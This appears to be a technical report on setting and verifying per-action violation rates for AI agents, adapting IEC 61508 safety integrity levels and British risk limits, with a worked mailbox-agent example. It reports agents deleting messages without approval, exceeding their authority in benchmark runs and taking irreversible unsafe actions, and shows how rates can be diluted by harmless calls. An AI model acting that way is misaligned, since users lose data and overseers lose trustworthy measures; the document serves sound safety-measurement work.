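# Setting and verifying per-action violation rates for long-horizon AI agents

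## Safety integrity levels and what they would measure in an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Its per-action violation rate is the share of its actions that break a stated rule about what it may do. An operator can set a ceiling on that rate and then gather evidence that the agent stays under it. This method comes from industrial safety engineering. Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for refineries, or door locks for lifts, state in advance how often the protective device may fail, then argue from calculations, tests and operating records that it stays within that limit.

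The reference standard for this work is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes technical standards for electrical equipment. It applies across industries, and the railway, process and car industries have their own adaptations. The current edition is the second, published in April 2010 (IEC, 2010).

### From a source of harm to a number

IEC 61508 covers protective systems that contain electrical, electronic or programmable parts. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a reprint of ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety, uses the same basic terms. Harm is injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Statisticians also use "hazard" for the probability that a first failure comes at a given step, and work on agents needs both senses. Risk combines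 the probability of harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a particular context, given the current state of the art.

Suppose analysts estimate that a pressure vessel in a chemical plant would burst about once in 10 years with only its ordinary controls, and they decide that the plant can tolerate one burst in 20,000 years. The risk must then fall by a factor of 2,000. If an automatic shutdown system has to provide the whole reduction, it may fail on at most 1 in 2,000 of the occasions when the pressure climbs too high. If a mechanical relief valve already cuts the risk by a factor of 10, and the valve and the shutdown system fail independently, the shutdown system has to cut the remaining risk by a factor of only 200 and may fail at most 1 time in 200.

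In the standard's vocabulary, the vessel is the equipment under control. The shutdown system performs a safety function, meaning it brings the vessel to a safe state or keeps it there, and each dangerous rise in pressure is a demand on that function. Engineers are supposed to add such a function only after trying to make the design itself safer, for instance by running the vessel at a lower pressure. The number for the shutdown system therefore comes late in the analysis, once the engineers know what the plant would do without it. IEC 61508 does not prescribe the number for any particular plant, because the number depends on how much harm is tolerable, and people who know the application have to judge that.

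### Two scales for two kinds of protection

The standard divides permitted failure rates into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the least strict, to SIL 4, the strictest.

| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
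| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The shutdown system needs SIL 3 if it is allowed to fail at most 1 time in 2,000. With the relief valve in place, it is allowed to fail 1 time in 200, so it needs only SIL 2.

A lift shows why there are two scales. Steel jaws under the cabin grip the guide rails if the cabin runs too fast, which never happens in most lifts. The jaws could seize up for years before anyone noticed, so the number of failures per hour of service would be a poor measure of a passenger's safety. The useful measure is the probability that the jaws fail when someone needs them. The lock that holds the cabin still while the doors are open, by contrast, has to work at every stop, hundreds of times a day. If it fails, a passenger will be exposed to the failure within minutes, so the frequency of failures is close to the frequency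 of dangerous situations.

The dividing line is one demand a year, which also explains why the figures for each level differ by a factor of 10,000 between the scales. A year has 8,760 hours, so a device that fails dangerously 10^-5 times per hour does so about 0.09 times a year. A device that faces one demand a year and fails on a tenth of its demands fails about as often. The two scales agree only at one demand a year, so a SIL is incomplete without a statement of how often the function has to act.

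Both scales also have a lower limit. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of Part 1, keeps the lowest target for a single safety-related system at 10^-5 per demand or 10^-9 per hour. According to a note in the draft, these limits represent what engineers can currently achieve with relatively complex systems. Simple devices may fail less often.

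### Random failures and systematic faults

Relay contacts corrode, and nobody can predict the day a particular relay will fail, but a manufacturer with records on 100,000 relays can state a failure rate per hour with some confidence. Engineers call failures from this kind of wear random hardware failures. They combine the failure rates of the parts into a rate for the whole device, and the SIL scales work best for this calculation.

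A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, and people can remove it only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar. If a programmer types the wrong pressure limit into a shutdown program, every copy of the program will fail whenever the pressure lies between the right limit and the wrong one, even on a new computer.

The IEC draft states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it still allows developers to claim the target failure rate for a safety function if they have met all the requirements. For software, those requirements are largely about development methods. The companion draft on software, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), Part 3, has a binding annex on the choice of techniques. It also devotes some 45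 pages to the properties that give software its "systematic capability", a grade for how well its development guards against design faults. A team that declares its software fit for SIL 3 on the hourly scale has followed the methods listed for that level. SIL 3 allows at most one dangerous failure in ten million hours, but the team need not have observed the software for that long. The claimed rate rests on the industry's experience that the listed methods work.

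An AI model has no parts that wear, so when an agent breaks a rule the fault is systematic in this sense, even if it looks random. The randomness comes from the variety of situations the agent meets, and often also from random sampling of the model's output. TR 5469 contains a similar observation, that many AI models are deterministic but their output appears probabilistic in a complex environment. An agent's violation rate therefore depends on both the agent and its circumstances, and the same agent will have a different rate when the circumstances change. The main objection to such rates is based on this dependence.

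### One run in a mailbox

An action is one tool call or other operation that an agent uses to read or change something outside itself. A run, which papers often call a trajectory, is the sequence of actions the agent takes on one task. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear an overfull mailbox. The agent may read, label and archive any message, but must not delete one without the user's approval. It takes 200 actions: it searches and reads 110 times, labels or archives 60 times, asks for approval 10 times, sometimes for several messages at once, and deletes 20 messages. The user had approved 19 of the deletions. The other message is a receipt that the agent mistakes for advertising and deletes without asking.

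That deletion is a violation, meaning an action that breaks a stated rule. (Sometimes a set of actions breaks a rule that none of them would break alone.) The run's violation rate is 0.5 percent if all 200 actions are counted, and 5 percent if only the 20 deletions are. A stated rate therefore means little without knowing which kind of action is in the denominator, which kind of violation is in the numerator, and under what conditions the agent worked. An operator also needs many runs to establish a rate, just as it takes more than one broken relay to establish a failure rate for relays.

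Run-level risk is the probability that a run contains at least one violation. This is the risk the user cares about, because they hand over a whole mailbox rather than a single action. It depends on the per-action violation rate, the length of the run, and whether violations cluster.

If a company's agents carry out 10,000 runs a day, each of 200 actions, they take 2 million actions a day. The company should then expect two violations a day at a rate of one per million actions, and 20 a day at one per 100,000.

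With these terms the parts of IEC 61508 have rough counterparts:

| In IEC 61508 | For the mailbox agent |
|---|---|
| Hazardous event | The user loses a message for good |
| Demand | An occasion to break the rule, such as a message that looks like rubbish |
| Probability of failure on demand | Violations per occasion |
| Dangerous failures per hour | Violations per action |
| SIL band | Target rate for a severity class, that is, for violations with similar consequences |

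*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) also draws this connection. It proposes measures for whole runs, including the rate of unsafe actions, and relates them to TR 5469 as quantitative evidence that a functional-safety analysis could use where it applies. Someone would still have to carry out that analysis, and the paper does not present its framework as a functional-safety standard.

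A target for agents read straight off the SIL table would depend almost entirely on the scale chosen. If the company treats every action as a demand and aims for SIL 4, the permitted rate is between 10^-5 and 10^-4 per action, and its fleet may commit 20 to 200 violations a day. If it assumes that a run lasts an hour and uses the hourly scale, SIL 4 allows the same fleet one violation in about 27 years at the lax end of the band and one in about 270 years at the strict end. The two readings differ by a factor of two million. The hourly reading is closer to the intent of the standard, because the low-demand scale is meant for functions that have to act no more than once a year, while an agent has occasions to break a rule all day long. But even the hourly figure comes from a table made for dangerous failures, and some violations, such as wrongly deleting a newsletter, are hardly dangerous.

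### Where the comparison strains

A SIL belongs to a protective function, which is normally separate from the thing it protects against. The chemical plant's shutdown system watches for one condition and acts on it, which is why engineers can analyse it and test it to a stated rate. The mailbox agent corresponds to the system that runs the plant. In IEC 61508's terms, it is part of the equipment under control, or of that equipment's ordinary control system.

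A SIL would properly apply to something outside the agent, such as a check in the mail server that refuses any deletion the user has not approved. A check that can block an action before it happens is called a gate. Every attempt at an unapproved deletion is a demand on the gate, so the agent's violation rate becomes the rate of demands. If the agents in the example fleet attempt an unapproved deletion once in 10,000 actions, the gate receives 200 demands a day. If it lets through 1 in 1,000 of them, the company loses a message about every five days. The agents' violation rate and the gate's failure rate multiply, as the rates for the relief valve and the shutdown system did, with the same proviso that the gate must not be weakest against the attempts the agents are most likely to make.

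Many agents have no gate for many of their rules. A mail server can check whether an approval exists, but no simple program can check whether a summary leaves out something the user needed to know. For such rules, the agent's own restraint is the only protection, so a target rate has to apply to the agent itself. The agent then does two jobs that IEC 61508 would normally give to separate systems, so the model that misjudges a message also has to detect the mistake.

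The source of demands also differs. In the plant, the physical process produces demands, and the shutdown system has no influence on how often they come. An agent's demands depend partly on its own choices. If it sorts the mailbox by deleting in bulk, it has far more occasions to break the rule than if it archives everything, so its violation rate per action can rise while its rate per occasion stays the same.

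Not every violation is harmful. Deleting a newsletter breaks the same rule as deleting a contract, so target rates need severity classes. IEC 61508 defines harm mainly as injury and physical damage, although the IEC draft allows the standard to be used where a failure would mainly damage equipment or products. The standard largely excludes deliberate attack. Analysts must consider malicious action when they study the hazards, but they have to turn to security standards for the defences. This is a large omission for an agent that reads mail from strangers.

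### AI in the functional-safety standards

International standards bodies have begun to address AI in protective systems, though with machinery and vehicles in mind more than office agents. ISO/IEC TR 5469, first published as *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It is a technical report, so its guidance is not binding. When the committee wrote it, mature functional-safety standards either did not address AI or prohibited it.

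TR 5469 classifies AI along two lines, one of which is how the AI is used. At level A1, the AI is part of the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically. At A2, it is part of the system but cannot make decisions, as with a diagnostic aid. Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that engineers use only during development. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and the report's example is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. At level D, the AI is segregated so that it cannot affect the safety function.

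The other classification is by technology. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards. Class II is AI that needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. Class III is AI for which no known set of methods would reduce the risk sufficiently. Deep learning models, which include language models, "are more likely classified as Class II or Class III".

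In the mailbox example, an agent whose own restraint is the only protection resembles level A1. An agent behind a gate resembles level C, since its behaviour sets the demand rate on the gate. For Class III technology, the classification table has the same entry at every level from A1 to C: no appropriate set of properties and methods was known at the time of publication. Level D is the only level at which the existing concepts apply to every class of AI. To reach level D, an operator would have to show that the agent cannot alter or bypass the gate, and that the gate holds however often the agent runs into it. Language-model agents seem likely to belong in Class III when the work is as open-ended as clearing a mailbox. If they do, the operator can make a conventional safety claim for the gate but not for the agent.

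TR 5469 nonetheless allows the use of failure rates. Where developers cannot prove that a core function is correct, they are to derive acceptable failure rates from the goals for the whole system and justify them. If they demonstrate a rate by testing, they should record the method and the results. The target rate and the desired confidence determine how large the test set must be. According to the report, testing gives a confidence interval for the error rate on a given distribution of inputs, not a hard upper bound, and the interval is useful only if the test inputs are sufficiently similar to those in real use. Developers also lack a specification to check a trained model against, and training data added to reduce one risk can interfere with the measures against another.

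Ladkin (2024), in a critical comment on TR 5469 titled *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, called it an open question how engineers can verify and validate machine-learning components in safety-critical systems at all.

ISO/IEC is drafting a successor to TR 5469 that will contain actual requirements. The new technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. Its scope, given in the German standards institute DIN's project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, closely follows that of TR 5469 but adds that engineers should use the document together with existing functional-safety standards. The drafting group met in Sydney in October 2025. Describing the direction of the work that week, Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote in *ISO and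 IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025) that people "put some data into a system and cheer if it showed nice behaviour". Kindermann wanted to talk to the AI world about managing requirements and configurations and about solid proof that a concept is valid. The latest step recorded by ISO/IEC is the close of the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, the examples, on 11 April 2026.

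IEC 61508 itself will depend on TS 22440. The 2025 draft of the third edition covers Class I software directly and Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. For Class III, it allows a SIL for the hardware that runs the software but makes no provision for the software itself. Voting on Part 1 of the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still listed it as in development at that stage. The 61508 Association, an industry group that supports use of the standard, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

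## What counts as an action and what counts as a violation

The mailbox agent's one wrong deletion was 0.5 percent of its actions, or 5 percent of its deletions. The gap widens with more runs and more ways of counting. Suppose the company reviews 100 similar runs, in which the agents took 20,000 actions and deleted 12 messages without approval. Those deletions occurred in 9 of the runs.

### Six rates from one log

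| What the company divides by | Number in the log | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model wrote | 6,000,000 | 0.0002 percent |
| Tool calls | 20,000 | 0.06 percent |
| State-changing calls (label, archive, delete) | 8,000 | 0.15 percent |
| Occasions on which the rule applies | 3,000 | 0.4 percent |
| Deletions | 2,000 | 0.6 percent |
| Runs (9 with at least one violation) | 100 | 9 percent |

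The largest figure is 45,000 times the smallest, and all six are correct.

Tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes, are easy to count, but most of them belong to the agent's reasoning, and the agent can only affect the mailbox by calling a tool. Tool calls are more directly related to the harm, but more than half of them here are searches and reads, which cannot lose a message. Counting only state-changing calls leaves those out, though for a privacy rule the count would have to include reads, since reading can itself be the violation. An occasion is a moment when the rule applies and the agent could break it, in this case a message that looks like rubbish. The agents encountered 3,000 such messages. They deleted 1,988 with approval and 12 without, and archived or left the other 1,000.

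Measures with similar names can have different denominators. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), a benchmark of agents that handle money, defines the violation rate as the share of executed actions that are violations. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that control robots, the "safety violation rate" is the share of task executions with at least one unsafe action. For the mailbox log, the first definition gives 0.06 percent if every tool call counts as an executed action, and the second gives 9 percent.

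### Diluting a rate with harmless calls

Suppose a developer changes the agent so that it opens messages one at a time instead of in batches. Each run now has 310 searches and reads, up from 110, so the 100 runs contain 40,000 actions. The agents still delete the same 12 messages without approval. The rate per action has halved to 0.03 percent, so a company with a ceiling of 0.05 percent now passes where it failed before, even though no user's mail is safer. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example if a mail server starts returning search results in shorter pages.

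Counting only state-changing calls removes this loophole, but the denominator still grows if archiving a message becomes two calls, one to add a label and one to take the message out of the inbox. The denominator can also shrink when one call does more work. An agent that writes a script to delete 500 messages has taken one action, and the company must decide whether it committed one violation or up to 500. *RT-Safe* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated street, has explicit rules for such cases. It counts walking on the road outside a crossing once per excursion, and it records a violation and the resulting collision as two separate events.

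The number of occasions is harder to inflate, because extra reads do not create more messages that look like rubbish. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, divides by the number of such occasions to separate how reliable a robot is at each one from how often they arise. It also reports how many of a task's safety obligations came up at all, since the rate for a robot that encounters few of them is based on a small and unrepresentative sample.

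An agent's overall violation rate also depends on the mix of situations in which it is tested. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of agents with memory, agents took an unsafe action in 12.9 percent of trials in which the prompt explicitly forbade it. Backup deletion, one of the five scenarios, accounted for 83 of the 116 unsafe actions. The rate was 46.1 percent in that scenario and 4.6 percent across the other four. If backup deletion had made up half the trials and these two rates had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 25 percent.

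An agent can also look safe because it does very little. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) sorts each safety-critical moment in a phone agent's work into a safe action, an unsafe action or no useful action. If the mailbox agents had got stuck on half of the 3,000 messages and still wrongly deleted 12, the rate per occasion would remain 0.4 percent, but the rate among occasions when they acted would be 0.8 percent. For this reason, *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* excludes cases without an action from its denominator and reports their share separately.

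### Rules for programs and rules for judges

Counting violations needs as much care as counting actions. A program can check some rules, such as the one on deletions, but not others, so many evaluations combine methods. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses programs to detect violations that show up directly in a tool's arguments, its results or the changed environment, and a language model to judge cases where the request or the meaning of an action needs interpretation. It counts only executed actions, so it leaves out attempts that a safeguard blocked. This works for measuring harm, but a company with a gate also needs the number of blocked attempts, because they are part of the demand on the gate.

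Written rules can also leave room for interpretation. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested an agent in simulated airline customer service, where the policy requires the customer's confirmation. Under a strict reading, 66.3 percent of the agent's state-changing calls broke the policy. Under a more permissive reading, which allows one confirmation to cover a batch of calls, 36.8 percent of the same calls did. The paper's gate also affected the denominator. It cut violations from 234 to 3, a factor of 78, but the rate fell only 26-fold because the agent also made fewer state-changing calls.

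Technical permissions are a poor substitute for the rule itself. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) points out that organisations grant permissions by role and change them slowly, but assign tasks hour by hour. An agent may have valid access to another agent's tickets when its task gives it no reason to touch them. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes limits on data, tools, scope and time. A program can check tool use against a list of permitted tools, but whether the agent has exceeded the scope of a request depends on what the user meant.

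Some violations consist of several permitted actions. The mailbox agent might read a letter from the user's doctor, add a summary to a notes file and share that file with a colleague. Each step is allowed, but together they disclose medical information. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which models how risk builds up over a run, finds communication and data-handling tasks more prone to this than technical ones, and concludes that checking steps one by one misses it. The company can count the disclosure as one violation and assign it to the action that completes it, which here is sharing the file. The grader then needs to see the earlier steps, because the last call looks harmless in isolation.

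### Severity classes

Suppose nine of the 12 wrongly deleted messages were newsletters, two were receipts and one was a signed contract. If a developer teaches the agent to leave newsletters alone, the rate per action falls by three quarters, but the agent is still as likely to delete a contract as before. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes severity in agents' work as heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. A rate that pools all violations therefore mainly measures the benign ones.

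Severity classes avoid this by counting each group of violations separately. In the log, the rates are 4.5 violations per 10,000 actions for newsletters, 1 for receipts and 0.5 for contracts. The company should assign the class by what could reasonably have followed from the action. Deleting a contract still counts in the contract class if the user happens to have another copy, because the agent had no information about that copy.

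### Finding the first wrong step

In a long run, it can be hard to tell which action was wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, built a benchmark called Traverse for this problem. Its 1,423 runs contain 44,341 steps and come from software repair, terminal work and bioinformatics. The software and terminal runs average about 30 steps, and the longest runs have 200. Each step consists of the agent's thought, its action and the environment's response.

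Annotators marked a step as wrong if it met three conditions: the agent committed to something rather than just reading, the decision was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. These mistakes may or may not break a rule, but the second condition is also useful for counting violations, because it avoids judging a decision by what was learned later. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, two annotators scored 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was.

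Six leading models from earlier in 2026 did much worse as judges. The best of them picked the exact first mistake in 26.8 percent of the failed software runs and 32.3 percent of the failed terminal runs. On the bioinformatics runs, which average only 10 steps, the best result was 63.2 percent. The judges were often close to the right step. For example, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9 percent of failed software runs but came within three steps in 48.7 percent. A small model that the researchers trained on such labels located mistakes better than these much larger models, so the weakness seems partly due to training.

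The position of the first mistake affects the count because mistakes come in series. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0 percent of the time in software work and 5.3 percent in terminal work. After a wrong step, the next one was wrong 40.4 and 58.1 percent of the time, respectively. A grader that counts every wrong step will therefore count one misjudgement many times, while a grader that stops at the first will miss later, unrelated mistakes. The log should mark which errors follow from earlier ones, although about 43 percent of failed runs had no single turning point.

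A separate safety audit by Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. Some were in runs the benchmark had scored as solved. A basic text-pattern search missed 77 percent of the 65, which limits how much we can rely on simple program checks to catch destructive actions.

### When the grader is wrong

A grader that reviews each action can miss violations and flag harmless actions. Its recall is the share of real violations that it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. The rate it reports is

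observed rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the example fleet, which takes 2 million actions a day, has a true violation rate of 10^-5, or 20 violations a day. A grader with 90 percent recall and a false-alarm rate of 10^-3 catches 18 of them and also flags about 2,000 harmless actions. The observed rate is then about 10^-3, some 100 times the true rate, and fewer than 1 in 100 flags is real. Perfect recall would barely improve this. The company would also barely notice if its agents got worse, because doubling the number of violations would raise the daily number of flags only from 2,018 to 2,036.

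In principle, the company can calculate the true rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the observed rate and dividing the result by recall minus the false-alarm rate. But it would need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely, because an error of just 1 percent, 0.00101 instead of 0.00100, is as large as the true rate. Even a test on 10 million actions known to be harmless would typically have a sampling error of that size.

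People can review the flags instead. At two minutes each, 2,018 flags take 67 hours, or a day's work for eight or nine reviewers. If they confirm 18 violations and the grader's recall is 90 percent, the true number is about 20. The recall has to be measured separately, for example with violations that testers plant, and those may be easier to spot than real ones. The deletion rule requires none of this, because a program can compare every deletion with the approvals and raise almost no false alarms. A rate of one in 100,000 is far easier to establish for such a rule than for one that needs a judge.

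### Two benchmark figures and their units

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 everyday tasks modelled on users' requests to their personal assistants, drawing on over 10 million queries. The agents work in a folder of messy and partly outdated files, with a median of 188 files per task across most of the tasks. A language model grades 90 of the tasks against written criteria, 381 for safety and 340 for correctness, and code tests check the other ten.

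The November edition covered 12 models in five harnesses, the software through which a model reads files and acts. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports that 26,151 of that edition's 53,100 runs met every correctness requirement, and 2,589 of those, or 9.9 percent, failed on safety. In the December edition, which had 19 models and 84,600 runs, 4,560 of the 40,871 correct runs failed on safety, or 11.2 percent. The rate ranged from 4.2 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 23.0 percent for GLM-5.3 Flash.

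Some of these failures are omissions rather than actions. On the tasks chosen for public release, the most frequently failed safety criterion, which 646 of 846 runs failed, required a plan for the afternoon to allow for a child's school pickup. An agent could fail it by leaving the pickup out, and a per-action rate can't count that omission because it involves no tool call. ShellBench also does not grade the severity of failures.

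The judge is another source of uncertainty. Human annotators confirmed 10 of the 17 safety failures they checked and 81 of the 84 passes. Passes are far more common than failures, so even a small share of wrong passes could outnumber the wrong failures and make the true failure rate higher than the judge's. EconoTimes also reports that when the judge graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

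The other figure comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria and a list of actions outside the agent's authority. The agent can always finish the task without taking any of the listed actions, but nothing prevents it from taking them. They ran each task once with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

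Agents took at least one listed action in 19.2 percent of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 configurations, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. Tasks where overstepping caused no direct harm to safety or privacy accounted for 36.6 percent of the cases, so a benchmark that looked only for such harm would have missed them. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100 sampled runs. That is accurate enough to measure a rate near 20 percent, but it would be useless for a rate of one in 100,000, because a false-alarm rate of even 1 percent would produce about a thousand false alarms for every violation.

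Neither study's headline figure can be converted into a rate per action. Zhang and colleagues count a run once, however often the agent oversteps in it. If every such run contained exactly one overstep, a rate of 19.2 percent of runs would equal 1.9 percent of actions in 10-action runs and 0.55 percent in 35-action runs. With five oversteps in each, the rates per action would be five times as high. The choice of tasks matters even more, because the tasks reproduce situations in which agents are known to have overstepped, and ordinary work presumably contains fewer of them. The judge can lower the figure, since it looks only for listed actions and misses any other overstep. The tasks are also short, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and do not represent long delegated work such as the example fleet's 200-action runs.

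### Scores for safety and consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, try to keep frequency and severity apart. Their compliance score is the share of tasks without a violation. For each task with one, they take the worst violation and give it a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for low, medium or high severity. The harm score is 1 minus the average of these weights. The combined safety score is

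safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Suppose that in the mailbox log seven runs lost only newsletters, one lost the two receipts and one lost the contract. Compliance is 0.91, the average weight is 3.25 / 9, or 0.36, and the safety score is 0.9675. An agent that lost only newsletters, in 13 runs, would get the same score, because these weights count a lost contract the same as four lost newsletters. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and leave it out of their overall reliability score, arguing that averages hide rare catastrophes. The same argument applies within the safety score and supports a separate rate for each severity class.

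Their consistency measures can help check the denominator. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate over repeated runs of a task. A task where the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one where it succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Trajectory consistency compares how often different types of action occur in repeated runs, and in what order. Resource consistency falls as cost, time or the number of calls varies more between runs. Across 15 models, agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order, and their use of tokens and computing power varied widely. If the number of calls also varies widely, so will the violation rate per call, even when the number of violations stays the same.

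The newest models had much lower violation rates in simulated customer service, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. High-severity violations were rare. But Rabanser and colleagues ran the test's 26 tasks five times each, and about 130 runs per model are too few to learn much about a violation that happens once in a thousand runs.

### Reporting steps and runs together

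If all 12 unapproved deletions had happened in a single run, perhaps because the agent took one approval to cover a whole folder, the rate per action would still be 0.06 percent, but only one user in 100 would have lost mail instead of nine. *SafeManip* notes that the rate per run, in turn, treats a single brief lapse the same as a sustained or repeated violation, so the benchmark also reports the counts behind its rates. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend plotting violations against the length of the run and breaking them down by tool and action. They also suggest measuring the time to a violation, which shows whether agents go wrong early or only after long work.

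For the mailbox agents, the company could report that 100 runs included 20,000 tool calls and 2,000 deletions, that 12 of the deletions were unapproved, including one of a contract, and that 9 runs contained at least one violation. It should add that a program checked every deletion against the approvals. Readers could then calculate the rate they need and see whether next month's agent made twice as many calls to do the same work.

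## Deriving a per-action target from the harm that can be tolerated

The company can use the mailbox log to calculate how often its agents break a rule, but to set the rate it will allow, it has to start from the harm it can tolerate and work back to a single action. The engineers did this when they went from one burst vessel in 20,000 years to a shutdown system that may fail 1 time in 2,000.

### From a lost contract to a rate per action

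The company begins by naming the harm: a user permanently loses a message that nobody can replace, such as a signed contract. It then decides how often this may happen across the whole deployment. Suppose it settles on once in ten years. The example fleet takes 2 million actions a day, or 7.3 × 10^8 a year, so the target is

0.1 violations per year ÷ (7.3 × 10^8 actions per year) = 1.4 × 10^-10 violations per action

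or about one in seven billion.

This assumes that every such deletion goes through. If a gate in the mail server stops 99 percent of them, the agents may attempt ten a year, and the target rises to 1.4 × 10^-8 per action. This higher target counts blocked attempts too, and it holds only if the gate does not tend to miss the same deletions that the agents get wrong. For a minor violation, such as wrongly deleting a newsletter, the company might tolerate one a day across the fleet, which gives a target of 5 × 10^-7 per action.

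| Severity class | Violations per year | Per run | Per action | Per action, fleet ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, no gate | 0.1 | 2.7 × 10^-8 | 1.4 × 10^-10 | 1.4 × 10^-11 |
| Serious, attempts behind a 99 percent gate | 10 | 2.7 × 10^-6 | 1.4 × 10^-8 | 1.4 × 10^-9 |
| Minor | 365 | 1 × 10^-4 | 5 × 10^-7 | 5 × 10^-8 |

The agents in the mailbox log commit violations far more often than these targets allow. They deleted one contract in 20,000 actions, a rate about 3,600 times the relaxed target, although a single event gives only a very rough estimate. They also deleted nine newsletters, a rate 900 times the minor target.

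The last column shows the targets if the fleet grows tenfold and the company still tolerates the same number of violations a year. Every target becomes ten times stricter, so an agent that met its target last year may fail it this year without having changed. The company could instead keep the agents' own target at 1.4 × 10^-8 by improving the gate so that it stops 99.9 percent of the attempts rather than 99 percent.

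The allowance for the serious class also has to cover every kind of serious violation. If the company lists 20 kinds, such as forwarding a medical letter to a stranger or accepting a contract in the user's name, and divides the allowance equally among them, each kind gets 7 × 10^-12 per action without a gate. This leaves no allowance for any kind the company didn't think of.

The tolerated frequencies, once in ten years for a lost contract and once a day for a deleted newsletter, are judgements. The company therefore tolerates 3,650 newsletter deletions for every lost contract. If it is equally worried about the two classes, it treats a contract as 3,650 times as important as a newsletter. If that ratio seems wrong, at least one of the frequencies is wrong too.

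### Britain's limits on the risk of death

Other industries have had to make the same kind of judgement, and some have published their reasoning. Britain's best-known limits come from its workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which HSE published in 2001, puts the upper limit on an individual's risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for people outside the workplace who have to bear a risk for the benefit of society as a whole. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the operator has to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth.

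Under this rule, an operator that meets a numerical limit may still have to reduce the risk further. Suppose a lost contract costs a user £50,000 on average, and the mailbox company just meets its limit of one such loss every ten years. A further check that prevents nine in ten of the remaining losses would save £4,500 a year on average. If the check costs £5,000 a year, the company would have to install it, because the cost is only slightly higher than the benefit, not grossly higher.

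HSE describes its numbers as guidelines and notes that the upper limits "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. In construction, for example, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in 1999/2000. HSE can also act on a risk that is already in the broadly acceptable region. Gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were putting tenants at risk by skipping simple safety checks.

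HSE also says that an accident killing 50 or more people should not happen at a major industrial site more often than once in 5,000 years. This limit comes from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements.

*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) describes how chemical companies turn these limits into targets for single accident scenarios. Later HSE guidance extends the Canvey Island figure to other numbers of deaths. The fewer people an accident kills, the more often it may happen, up to once in 100 years for a single death. The limits cover all hazards together, so a company has to divide them among its scenarios. Companies set their own criteria but usually have to show that these are at least as strict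 as HSE's. In the experience of Stanley and colleagues, the criteria are often poorly justified, and analysts often confuse the risk to one person with the risk to a group.

The difference can determine whether a fleet of agents meets the limits. Suppose the example fleet managed medication instead of mail for 10,000 patients, with one run per patient per day, and each serious violation killed one patient. At one death in ten years, each patient's risk would be 1 in 100,000 a year, which is in HSE's tolerable region, but the fleet as a whole would exceed the group limit of one death in 100 years by a factor of ten.

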